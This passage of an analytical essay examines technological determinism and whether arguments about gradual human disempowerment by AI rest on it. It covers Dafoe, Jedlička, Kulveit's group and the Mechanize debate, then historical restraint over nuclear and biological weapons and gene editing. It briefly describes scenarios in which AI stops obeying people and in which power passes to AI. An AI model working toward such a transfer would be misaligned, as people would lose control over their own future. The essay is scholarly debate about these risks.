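The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted determinist theories into three kinds, which StudySmart's *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism* lists as normative, unintended-consequences and nomological accounts. The car can illustrate all three. On a normative account, planners come to care only about efficiency, so they keep widening roads and stop taking objections about noise or neighbourhoods seriously. On an unintended-consequences account, cars brought smog and sprawling suburbs, although nobody bought a car to get them. On a nomological account, the laws of nature and the technology of the day allowed society to develop in only one way, so suburbs had to follow once the engine existed.

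Bimber thought that only the nomological view, the theory of strict laws, counted as technological determinism. The other two views leave room for choice, since planners who care only about efficiency could learn to care about something else, and people can sometimes correct an effect they failed to foresee. Evidence that people had a choice therefore refutes only the nomological view.

### What the constructivists showed

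The most famous evidence that people's choices shape technology concerns the bicycle. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a study of how the penny-farthing, with its enormous front wheel, gave way to the low bicycle that people ride today. Athletic young men enjoyed riding the penny-farthing partly because it was dangerous, while women and older men feared it would pitch them over the handlebars. Designers tried many ways to satisfy these different riders. When the air-filled tyre appeared, its supporters promoted it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists, who did not mind the shaking, laughed at it. The racers wanted the tyre for its speed after riders using it began to win races.

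Pinch and Bijker showed that when the early bicycles were being built, people disagreed about what a good bicycle was, and that the design settled only as they came to agree. The early models were therefore not all steps towards the modern bicycle, even if they look that way in hindsight.

Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman made the general case against determinism in a 1985 collection, *The Social Shaping of Technology*. According to an article published by Taylor & Francis, the version they opposed assumes that technology stands outside society, that technologists merely apply science, and that technology changes society but not the reverse. Winner's example is the household refrigerator, which has an electric motor but could have burned gas. He attributes this to the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago.

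These cases refute the idea that influence runs only from technology to society. Riders' tastes changed the bicycle, and an industry's influence changed the refrigerator. But in both cases people were choosing between versions of a machine. Households would probably have had refrigerators whether gas or electricity won. Winner makes a much stronger claim when he writes that in technological change "nothing is historically necessary". To support it, he would need cases in which societies did without something as useful as refrigeration and did not suffer for it.

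### Dafoe's reply

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to recover what was valuable in the theory. He first checked how scholars use the term. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" in three leading journals in the history and sociology of technology, and reviewed the 20 highest-ranked results from each. He found that writers use the term mainly to dismiss other people's claims.

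All three journals belong to a field where constructivism is strong, so these 60 papers are little evidence of what economists or military historians believe. They do suggest that critics have called others technological determinists far more often than anyone has accepted the label, which makes it easy to refute a version of determinism that nobody holds.

Dafoe treats determinism as a family of claims. Determinists put more weight than constructivists on technology's autonomy (how far it develops independently of what people want) and on its power to shape society. A person can believe in one without the other. For example, someone might think that nobody could have prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but that governments remained free to decide what to do with them. Someone else might think that a government freely chose to build motorways, which then determined where people lived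 for a century. Both beliefs also come in degrees, and Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, likewise place technological and social determinism on a continuum.

Dafoe thinks some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of the word "technology". If it means only machines, then work shifts in a factory are a social arrangement that people might change. If it also covers the skills and organisation needed to run the machines, the shifts are part of the technology, and it becomes much easier to show that technology shapes how people live.

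His main proposal is that constructivists and determinists may both be right, at different scales. A historian who studies one invention over ten years will find people arguing, lobbying and choosing, while one who compares whole societies over two centuries may find that most of them ended up with much the same technology.

Dafoe proposes that the large-scale pattern is explained by a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies make different choices about a new technology, and some of those that adopt it become richer or better armed. Those that decline it may then lose wars or trade, or copy their rivals out of fear. Eventually, most of the societies that are still independent have the technology, even if each of them debated it freely and nobody intended this result.

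Dafoe presents the mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism. In this theory, people try out various technologies and ways of organising themselves, and their circumstances determine which ones last. The theory gives a constructivist account when the preferences of influential groups determine what lasts, as with the bicycle, and a determinist one when armies and markets do.

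The mechanism works only if the technology confers a real advantage, at least one rival adopts it, and competition is harsh enough to hurt those who go without it. The argument also becomes circular if "useful" technology just means technology that survived, because it is then trivially true that useful technology survives. A proper test needs a measure of competitive pressure that does not depend on which technologies spread.

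### Swedish railways at two scales

The political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad attempted such a test in *Technological Change and the International System*. They also tell the story of Sweden's first railways, which looks quite different at Dafoe's two scales.

By 1853 members of the Swedish parliament had spent more than 25 years debating and rejecting state funding for railways. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen had twice obtained royal permission to build with private capital, but both attempts had failed. Some opponents warned that railways could spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out. Supporters now presented railways as a matter of national security, and Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared them to fortifications. Parliament soon agreed to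 fund them. Its members had known for some time that railways could move troops, but defence had now become urgent.

Sweden's decisions about railways could have gone differently. Parliament could have gone on waiting for private investors, the landowners could have won another vote, and a planner who cared less about defence could have drawn the lines elsewhere. But the outcome looks much less open across Europe over the whole century. Railways spread through monarchies and republics, some built with public money and some with private. National politics affected when a country built its network and who owned it, but hardly any European country that could afford railways went without them. If the Swedish parliament had refused again, it would probably have faced the same proposal at the next war scare, with more of Sweden's neighbours already connected by rail.

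### Two centuries of competition and adoption

One case cannot show that competition caused the wider pattern. Milner and Solstad therefore asked why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. New technology threatens people who have invested in older technology, and they lobby governments to block it. Milner and Solstad argue that foreign threats make governments more willing to overrule these opponents. In their mathematical model, the opponents also suffer if their country loses a dispute, so a greater threat weakens their resistance. Stalin expressed this motive in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union must make up a lag of 50 or 100 years in ten years or "go under".

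Their data cover 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. For each country and year, they measured how fast each technology's use per person was growing. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country sending fewer telegrams because it had telephones would not appear to be falling behind.

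They measured competition by how far a few states dominated the rest. Each state has a share, π, of the world's resources, averaged over population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. With n states, the concentration of power is

√[(Σπ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

This measure of concentration equals 0 if all states have equal resources and 1 if one state has them all. If there are only two states and one has three-quarters of the resources, it is 0.5. Milner and Solstad expect more competition when concentration is low, because a state is then more likely to face a rival of similar strength, and neither will readily back down. In their data, periods of low concentration had more wars and military spending.

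When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in technology use rose by about 31 per cent, from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. Over a decade, the slower rate increases use by about half and the faster one by nearly three-quarters. Similar-sized shifts in democracy, civil war or war between states had smaller effects.

Other results fit Dafoe's mechanism. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are little help against a foreign rival, the relationship became about 20 per cent stronger. It also held when they removed iron, steel and energy use from the measure of power. These partly measure technology, so including them might have produced a false link.

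The main model explains only about 9 per cent of the variation in how quickly a particular country took up a particular technology in a particular year. For the worldwide average in each year, concentration alone explains about 40 per cent. Part of the difference arises because averaging cancels out local accidents. That is also why historians can see a trend across the world that accidents obscure in the history of a single country.

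All this supports a weaker claim than Dafoe's. If concentration had risen by one standard deviation instead of falling, the same model implies growth of about 2.9 per cent a year, so technology would still have spread, but more slowly. Milner and Solstad also picked technologies that many countries came to use, so their sample leaves out any that societies successfully declined and cannot show that competition makes refusal impossible. They acknowledge that predicting later changes does not prove cause and effect.

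The Swedish case raises a further doubt, because concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. In their model, a fall of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The outbreak of war seems to have mattered more than the gradual shift in power. Parliament also acted because it feared weakness, before any enemy had taken advantage of Sweden's lack of railways. Such fear can be exaggerated, and governments can sometimes reduce it by reassuring one another.

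### Can competition decide how people live?

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe later connected competitive pressure and technology to the internal structure of states in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). "Anarchy" here means that no authority stands above states. To keep up with a rival, a state may need more than the rival's machines. Once mass conscript armies began winning wars, for example, a ruler who wanted one needed officials to count, tax and train the population. If competition can select forms of government as well as weapons, it could affect people's lives much more than the spread of railways or tractors suggests.

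But competition does not always favour the same form of government. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* distinguishes low-density systems of states, where competition produces larger but more decentralised empires, from high-density systems, where it produces larger and more centralised states. Competition speeds up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule. Knowing only that states are competing is therefore not enough to predict what kind of state will result.

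In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that rivalry between states will eventually bring about its own end. Because no authority stands above states, he argues, their weapons and wars tend to become more destructive. Meanwhile, individuals and groups struggle to make others recognise them as having a standing of their own, and he thinks this struggle cannot end while the world remains divided into sovereign states. He expects the two processes to lead through five stages: a bare system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and a world state, which alone may legitimately use organised violence. He guesses that this will happen within 100 years, though his argument does not depend on the date.

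Wendt starts from much the same rivalry as the state-conflict argument about AI. That argument predicts that states that fear one another will hand command to machines, whereas Wendt predicts a world state in which that fear has gone. Both predictions could come true if the handover happened first, but a world state that formed first would remove the pressure behind the handover. Competition alone does not determine which comes first. Wendt's conclusion also depends on his premise about recognition, so even on his account rivalry is only part of the explanation.

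Wendt's own claim that a world state is inevitable is doubtful. He compares its formation to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. Biologists can watch many embryos grow up, but there is only one international system, and a nuclear war might permanently interrupt its development. Wendt also accepts that progress may stall for long periods and that people's choices matter on every path.

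In an earlier article, *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992), Wendt had argued that states become hostile because of how they treat one another, not simply because there is no world government. No world government protects Norway and Sweden from each other, yet neither fears invasion by the other. Milner and Solstad's data are compatible with this view, because the concentration of power and the number of wars varied a great deal over two centuries without a world government. They also suggest that when a few states hold most of the power, those states find it easier to limit the spread of technology together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology.

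### Which versions survive

Strict-law determinism is discredited. Nobody has found laws by which a given technology leads to only one possible society, and similar factories operated under both American capitalism and Soviet communism. The idea that technology develops outside society is also discredited, because historians keep finding cases where customers, companies and governments changed its course. Critics are entitled to reject any argument that depends on either idea.

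Heilbroner's claim about the order of inventions remains plausible, but it helps explain why some things cannot happen yet more than it helps predict what must happen later. Hardly anyone disputes that technology has unintended consequences. The normative account may well be true of some societies, and Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. None of these views implies that people are powerless.

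Dafoe's competitive version is the most serious one that has not been refuted, because constructivists' evidence of choice in particular cases does not contradict it. The historical data give it moderate support. Competition appears to have sped up the adoption of technologies, but nobody has shown that it makes refusing them impossible. Dafoe does not think the pressure is inescapable either, and his forecast, like Heilbroner's, is conditional. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) warns that "ungoverned" military and economic competition could pull humanity's future towards whatever competes best, whether or not it is good. He thinks global institutions could in principle govern this competition, although building strong enough ones for powerful AI would be an unprecedented challenge. The best evidence against his mechanism would be cases in which societies gave up a technology that offered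 a real advantage and their rivals did not exploit the decision.

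## Are the disempowerment arguments a form of technological determinism?

A critic who dismisses the case for disempowerment as determinist has to show that it depends on one of the discredited versions of determinism. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the fullest attempt in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises "gradual scenarios" of disempowerment. He concentrates on two, one from Kulveit and colleagues and the other from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could build up until society collapses.

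Jedlička accuses these authors of determinism in two senses. The first is the philosophical view that technology drives history. The second is a habit of building scenarios around technical progress and neglecting how people might respond. The second accusation is milder and easier to prove, because someone can believe that people are able to redirect AI and still write a scenario in which no one tries.

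### What Jedlička finds missing

Jedlička's main complaint is that the two scenarios contain only positive feedback, which reinforces a change. In the scenarios, for example, firms that automate grow richer, use the money to influence the law, and then find it easier to automate further. He finds no negative feedback, which would counteract a change as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm.

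He then describes several things that could. People act on what they believe about AI as well as on what it does to them, a point he takes partly from Robert Merton's work on self-fulfilling prophecies. Shared beliefs can also lead people to organise. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He argues that the scenarios reduce people to "relatively static onlookers", although English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have gone on strike partly over AI. He thinks displaced professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

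Countries could also diverge because their institutions differ. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party firmly controls the economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds, and he objects that the gradual scenarios assume a fairly uniform rollout. He adds that early decisions can be hard to undo, as with Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a long commercial fight over the width of railway tracks.

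His last group of mechanisms comes from psychology. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children quickly bonded with robots that could not speak but offered warmth and touch. The children turned to the robots for comfort when their mothers were away. But psychologists also describe reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. Some people may therefore defend the AI systems in their lives while others rebel against them.

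Jedlička thinks such forces could produce a "social singularity", a break in the life of a society caused by expecting superintelligence rather than by superintelligence itself. Public alarm might become powerful enough to redirect AI development, or stop it before superintelligence arrives.

### Where the charge holds and where it misses

The charge of technological determinism fits some of the work Jedlička cites. According to him, Krook (2025) predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" in which people never challenge the AI systems that take over their decisions. Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025) model AI that improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. They explicitly assume no outside disruption except limited resources, which leaves politics out of the model.

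This criticism fits Kulveit and colleagues less well. They argue that AI will weaken defences such as elections, boycotts, strikes and soldiers' refusals to obey, which are all forms of negative feedback. They also ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and answer, "Not necessarily." They say people slowly developed cultural "antibodies" to harms such as spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, but fear that AI will change culture too quickly for people to do so again.

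Jedlička could reply that most of these defences already exist, whereas he is asking about new ones that disempowerment would provoke. This is a good objection. If half the office workers in a country lost their jobs, its politics would surely change. New parties might form, and old ones might compete to tax or restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues say little about such a backlash, and mainly argue that a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest.

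That answer depends on the order of events. Until a government has automated its police, the unemployed would be protesting in front of officers with unemployed relatives. If offices are automated long before security forces, people will have both a motive and the means to resist in the meantime. The simplified model in which wages rise before they collapse suggests that this period could be short, but the model only illustrates a possibility and does not estimate how long the period would last.

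Jedlička acknowledges the point about security forces but considers it peripheral to the paper. He adds in a footnote that the paper likens people to "cattle in an industrial farm" because its authors expect AI to neutralise or placate them. This misreads the passage. The comparison describes people in an extreme economic scenario who neither understand nor influence the economy that feeds them. It has nothing to do with putting down revolts, and the paper presents the scenario only as a possibility.

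He is also wrong to say that they ignore the effects of belief. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing skills that they expect AI to take over. Suppose fewer students study languages because they expect AI to do all translation. Publishers then struggle to find translators and turn to AI sooner. However, this example supports his complaint about feedback, because the belief only speeds up automation. The same expectation could lead translators to unionize and bargain for limits on AI, which the paper does not explore.

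Although Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", they don't assume that every country will adopt AI at the same speed. One of their worries is that cautious countries will fall behind.

If Europe restricted AI and became much poorer than its rivals but continued to govern itself, Europeans would have less influence over the world but would still decide a good deal about their own future. For disempowerment to become global, the stronger countries would have to conquer Europe, coerce it or tempt it into copying them. All of these are possible, but the argument for inevitability doesn't show why one of them must happen.

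Jedlička's example of China is not very reassuring either, because a government can control AI tightly without giving its citizens any say in how it does so. Kulveit and colleagues list greater control over society among the reasons states will want AI.

Their discussion of psychology covers attachment but not reactance. They expect AI companions to become popular because many people get too little affection and patience from other people, and they note that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma of AI romance. Jedlička is right that resentment could grow as well. But the experiment with children is evidence only of attachment, and he has no comparable evidence that AI provokes reactance strong enough to change a country's politics.

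Jedlička's historical examples have the same weakness as the story of the electric refrigerator. The Gauge Act determined the width of the tracks, but Britain would have had railways either way. The machine-breakers show that people resist, but they did not keep the power loom out of the textile industry. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

These examples make a smooth transition unlikely, but disempowerment does not have to be smooth. If people riot, lose, and never regain their influence, the central prediction of gradual disempowerment will have come true. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. He also warns that past societies' success in correcting their mistakes is no guarantee against an AI more intelligent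 than people. He shows that there are more possible futures than the scenarios describe, but not that the bad ones are improbable.

The milder accusation is therefore partly justified, because Kulveit and colleagues take continued progress in AI as given and pay too little attention to the opposition it might provoke. The philosophical accusation fails because, in their account, people and institutions replace one another's work with AI for local reasons, not because technology has a logic of its own that pushes people aside.

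### Determinism in every camp?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, extend the charge to almost everyone who argues about AI. They used discourse analysis, which means reading texts closely for the assumptions behind them. They chose one manifesto-like text from each of three camps:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for those who fear that AI will cause human extinction.
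- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, for the accelerationists, who want faster progress and less regulation.
- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), for critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and discrimination.

They compared what hopes or fears for the future each text expresses, whose interests and values it favours, what role it gives science, and how much it leaves to human choice. They found determinism in all three texts. MIRI considers catastrophe virtually certain without drastic international action. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but treats free markets and new technology as the only route to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless the communities it harms gain power over how researchers develop it.

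MIRI and DAIR, however, are making conditional forecasts. A doctor who warns that a patient will die of an infection without antibiotics is not a fatalist. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow opportunity to act and that DAIR calls for collective resistance. They still count both as determinist because each considers the outcome fixed if nobody adopts its remedy, a standard that would make nearly every serious warning determinist.

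The study's design also made this result likely. Oldenburg and Papyshev set out to investigate how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", which presupposes that they do. The findings depend on two researchers' reading of three texts, and the researchers describe their analysis as a snapshot of the debate.

Oldenburg and Papyshev make a better point about how few options each camp offers. If MIRI presents the choice as a worldwide halt or extinction, a reader who thinks a halt is impossible may give up, even if partial measures could reduce the risk. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments test policies on a small scale and revise them in light of the results. This is sensible for harms that people can see and repair. They recognise that people worried about extinction will object that there may be no second attempt, but they don't resolve that dispute.

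In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, ask why people expect AI to transform society. They trace the history of the idea and sort participants in the debate into two camps. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-term forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts are worth making.

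Past forecasts of technological progress are a good reason for modesty. In the early twentieth century the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from growth in coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge was surer that runaway technological progress would come than of how it would happen. Ten years later he gave a reason to expect it that is much like the one given today, that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligence before their competitors. Sceptics have made mistakes too. Theodore Modis fitted a curve to the early growth of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent.

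Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement comes down to three questions that science cannot settle:

1. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
2. Over what span of time is it reasonable to make predictions about technology?
3. Will new ideas overcome obstacles faster than new obstacles appear?

On the third question, progress accelerates if ideas outpace obstacles, stagnates if obstacles outpace ideas, and stays roughly steady if the two keep pace. Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of the favourable answer to all three questions.

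This argument is strong against people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who regards accelerating progress as humanity's destiny, but much weaker against the case for gradual disempowerment. An employer will replace an accountant with software that does the accounts well, whether or not the software is truly intelligent. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people could lose their influence through many small advances, so steady progress would be enough. Only stagnation would clearly defeat their argument, and it would have to begin before AI could replace most workers.

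Fisher and Severini suspect that the confidence of even cautious forecasts comes from bolder ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts instead. But the response rate in the more recent survey was only 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. These are fair doubts about how Bostrom arrived at his dates, but they matter less for the gradual disempowerment argument, which doesn't depend on a date.

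### A future "already written"

Some people do make the argument that the critics attack. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but not stop. The essay predicts the end of human work rather than of human control. If it is right, though, nobody can prevent the widespread adoption of AI that drives gradual disempowerment.

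Jan Kulveit, whom critics accuse of determinism, has made the same charge against Mechanize. In an online post, he called its essay "extreme technological determinism" and objected that it leaves out the possibility that humanity gets better at acting together. He also recalled that in 2023 Barnett had described a future in which people retire and cede power to AI, which eventually stops obeying them. Barnett gave this less than even odds at the time, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the danger and do something about it. Barnett replied to Kulveit that he objects to violent disempowerment, but that a voluntary transfer of power would probably be good or at least neutral. This explains why the prospect does not alarm him, but it does not address his earlier reason for thinking that people could avoid it.

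The longest reply is *Technocalvinism* by Luke Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs to build AI that serves individual users. Both sides therefore have a business interest in being right. The title refers to the Protestant reformer John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved.

The two sides first disagree about what convergent invention proves. Barnett and colleagues note that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet when they met in 1519 both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that problems often have only one efficient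 solution.

Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that different civilisations made independently. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a raised road more than 60 miles long but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas, further south, had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using them to pull carts.

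Drago's argument is stronger here. Even if the historians are right about the animals, local conditions kept people from using a familiar and useful idea for centuries. Simultaneous discoveries are limited as evidence in the same way as Heilbroner's examples. They suggest that inventions have prerequisites, but nobody can count the possible inventions that never appeared.

But Dafoe's theory applies where competition is harsh, so the wheel is not a counterexample to it. Before the Spanish arrived, no Mesoamerican state had to compete with a neighbour that used carts. AI companies and governments, by contrast, know that their rivals have much the same technology.

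Drago next complains that Mechanize changes its claim halfway through the essay. Mechanize first claims that the future course of civilisation is fixed, but when it discusses technologies that societies have restricted, it claims only that people cannot forgo those with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". On this view, nuclear power does not count because other fuels can replace it, whereas nuclear weapons, which have no equal substitute, spread to several countries. The complaint is justified, but the narrower claim is more plausible, and it could be true even if the broader one is false.

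Drago also tries to refute the narrower claim, with the example of renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it for years before it was competitive, and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. This shows that people can create a good substitute where none existed, but not that they can refuse a technology that has no substitute. The argument therefore depends on whether AI that assists workers can compete with AI that replaces them.

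Barnett and colleagues think that tools for workers cannot compete with full automation in the long run. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago replies that tools for workers have more potential customers, so their makers can learn and improve faster. That may be true for a while, but he admits that the market will shrink if automation takes away people's wages first, and that he cannot guarantee success. He also relied on AI agents being clumsy in 2025, and they have become much more capable since. Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument about long-run costs, though they assume that governments will let companies choose whichever option is cheaper.

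Drago's third complaint is that nobody could prove Mechanize wrong. If a society does without some technology, Mechanize's defenders can say that the technology's advantage was not decisive or that the society will adopt it eventually. For example, Barnett and colleagues call human cloning an apparent counterexample, but set it aside because it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

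This is a reasonable explanation, since a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up. But they never say how large or quick an advantage has to be, or how long a society must hold out before it counts as having refused. Drago is right that the essay as written is shielded from contrary evidence, but they could make its claim testable by setting those thresholds in advance.

Drago's last objection is a moral one, that belief in inevitability lets people do harm without feeling responsible for it, and that Mechanize uses this belief to recruit scarce engineers. Mechanize's essay does end with a job advertisement inviting readers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago takes this as a sign that Mechanize doesn't really believe the outcome is certain, because people who did would not need to work for it.

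Barnett and colleagues can consistently claim that full automation is certain and hire people to bring it forward, because they don't claim that its date is fixed. They also argue that automation would be good, since it could produce medical cures and great wealth. A self-serving motive would not make their argument false, and one reply to Kulveit said that the founders seemed to have held similar views well before they started the company.

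Yet if the date of automation matters enough for the founders to hire engineers, they are responsible for changing it. Drago quotes Barnett's estimate of about a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years. Barnett expects investments, welfare and charity to support people if that happens, but earlier automation would give governments less time to arrange such support. Another reply to Kulveit used the analogy of a car travelling at 60 miles an hour, which will stop whether the driver brakes or hits a wall, although the difference matters to the passengers.

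### Forecasts based on incentives

Suppose a biologist predicts that a fishery will collapse because every crew gains by catching more fish, whatever the other crews do. Better nets speed up the collapse, but she is not a technological determinist, because her forecast is based on incentives and she will revise it if the government enforces a quota. If she adds that no government could ever enforce a quota, she is making a second claim, about politics, which her knowledge of fish does not support.

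By this standard, Kulveit and colleagues do not deserve the label "technological determinist" in its usual, dismissive sense, because they propose changing the incentives that they expect to cause disempowerment. One could call them determinists in Dafoe's competitive sense, but nobody has refuted that version of determinism, so the label would not count against their argument.

The same goes for Dung's argument and the argument from conflict between states, which depend on competitors failing to coordinate, not on technology having a logic of its own. Sutton comes closer to the discredited view in his remarks about the development of the universe, but his four-step argument also depends on a failure to coordinate.

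An argument can appeal to incentives and still be determinist, as Mechanize's does. Barnett and colleagues write that "unavoidable economic incentives", together with physical constraints, have already fixed the future. By calling the incentives "unavoidable", they deny that people could change them by law or agreement, which makes their forecast determinist. To defend it, they need to show that societies have consistently failed to give up technologies that offered a large and rapid advantage. Their evidence is a handful of cases: nuclear weapons, the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption.

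## Have societies held back technologies that gave an advantage?

All four of Mechanize's cases are technologies that spread. Other researchers have collected cases in which people could have had a useful technology but did without it.

A case of restraint tests the determinist claim only if people knew how to build the technology or had a good idea how to find out. Those who held back must also have stood to benefit from it, and must have had no alternative that worked nearly as well. A society delays a technology if it builds it later than it could have, and forgoes it if it never builds it. Historians can measure a delay once it is over, but they can rarely be sure that a society has forgone a technology, because it may still build it.

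### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered with a conditional forecast. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975.

Jeffrey Heninger writes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay for the AI research group AI Impacts, that about ten countries have nuclear weapons today. Kennedy feared the world would reach that number within seven years, but it took more than sixty. Heninger adds that many more countries could have built the bomb, and quite a few were interested. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that governments began or considered some 31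 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden gave up its programme by the early 1970s, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Several things made this restraint possible. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them much of the protection their own bombs would have provided, and it pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop their nuclear weapons programmes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections. Inspectors could look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, and the plants that make them are hard to hide.

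Restraint did not always benefit the country that showed it. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Russia had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine may never have had a usable deterrent, but other governments have surely noticed what happened.

The two leading nuclear powers were much less restrained. By the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The superpowers did forgo some weapons. Nobody has exploded a bomb more powerful than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and the United States never built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But destroying a military target did not require such a bomb, so the United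 States lost little by not building it.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, although no treaty required this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling them.

Nixon gave up less than it may seem when he renounced biological weapons. They act slowly and are hard to aim, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly have helped poorer countries, so it was in the United States' own interest that nobody have one.

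The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the leak only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have established the cause.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest evidence that a state may sign a ban and ignore it. It also poses a problem for the argument that rivals must copy one another. American officials said publicly in the 1980s that they suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, yet the United States did not restart its own offensive programme. It did not need to, because the balance of power depended on nuclear missiles and Soviet biological weapons did little to change it. Heninger writes that no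 country openly has a biological weapons programme today, but the Soviet example shows that a country could have one in secret.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Heninger lists cloning a country's best soldiers among the things no state has done. But as Mechanize's founders point out, the benefits of cloning would come too slowly to make it very tempting.

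Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, could prevent disease. Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015) reports that a United Nations panel of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and ministers called for a halt to it in October 2015. The halt lasted until 2018, when it emerged that a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, had edited the genes of twin girls to make them immune to HIV. According to PACE's *Heritable genome editing in human beings*, scientists and ethicists around the world strongly criticised him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

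One known breach in a decade is a fairly good record for a technique that many laboratories could attempt. But couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few of them need editing. Scientists also don't know how to edit embryos to produce more intelligent children, which would be much more tempting. Some of the technique's opponents want only a delay. *Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing* (2025) reports one such appeal, by three scientific and advocacy societies.

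### Mirror life

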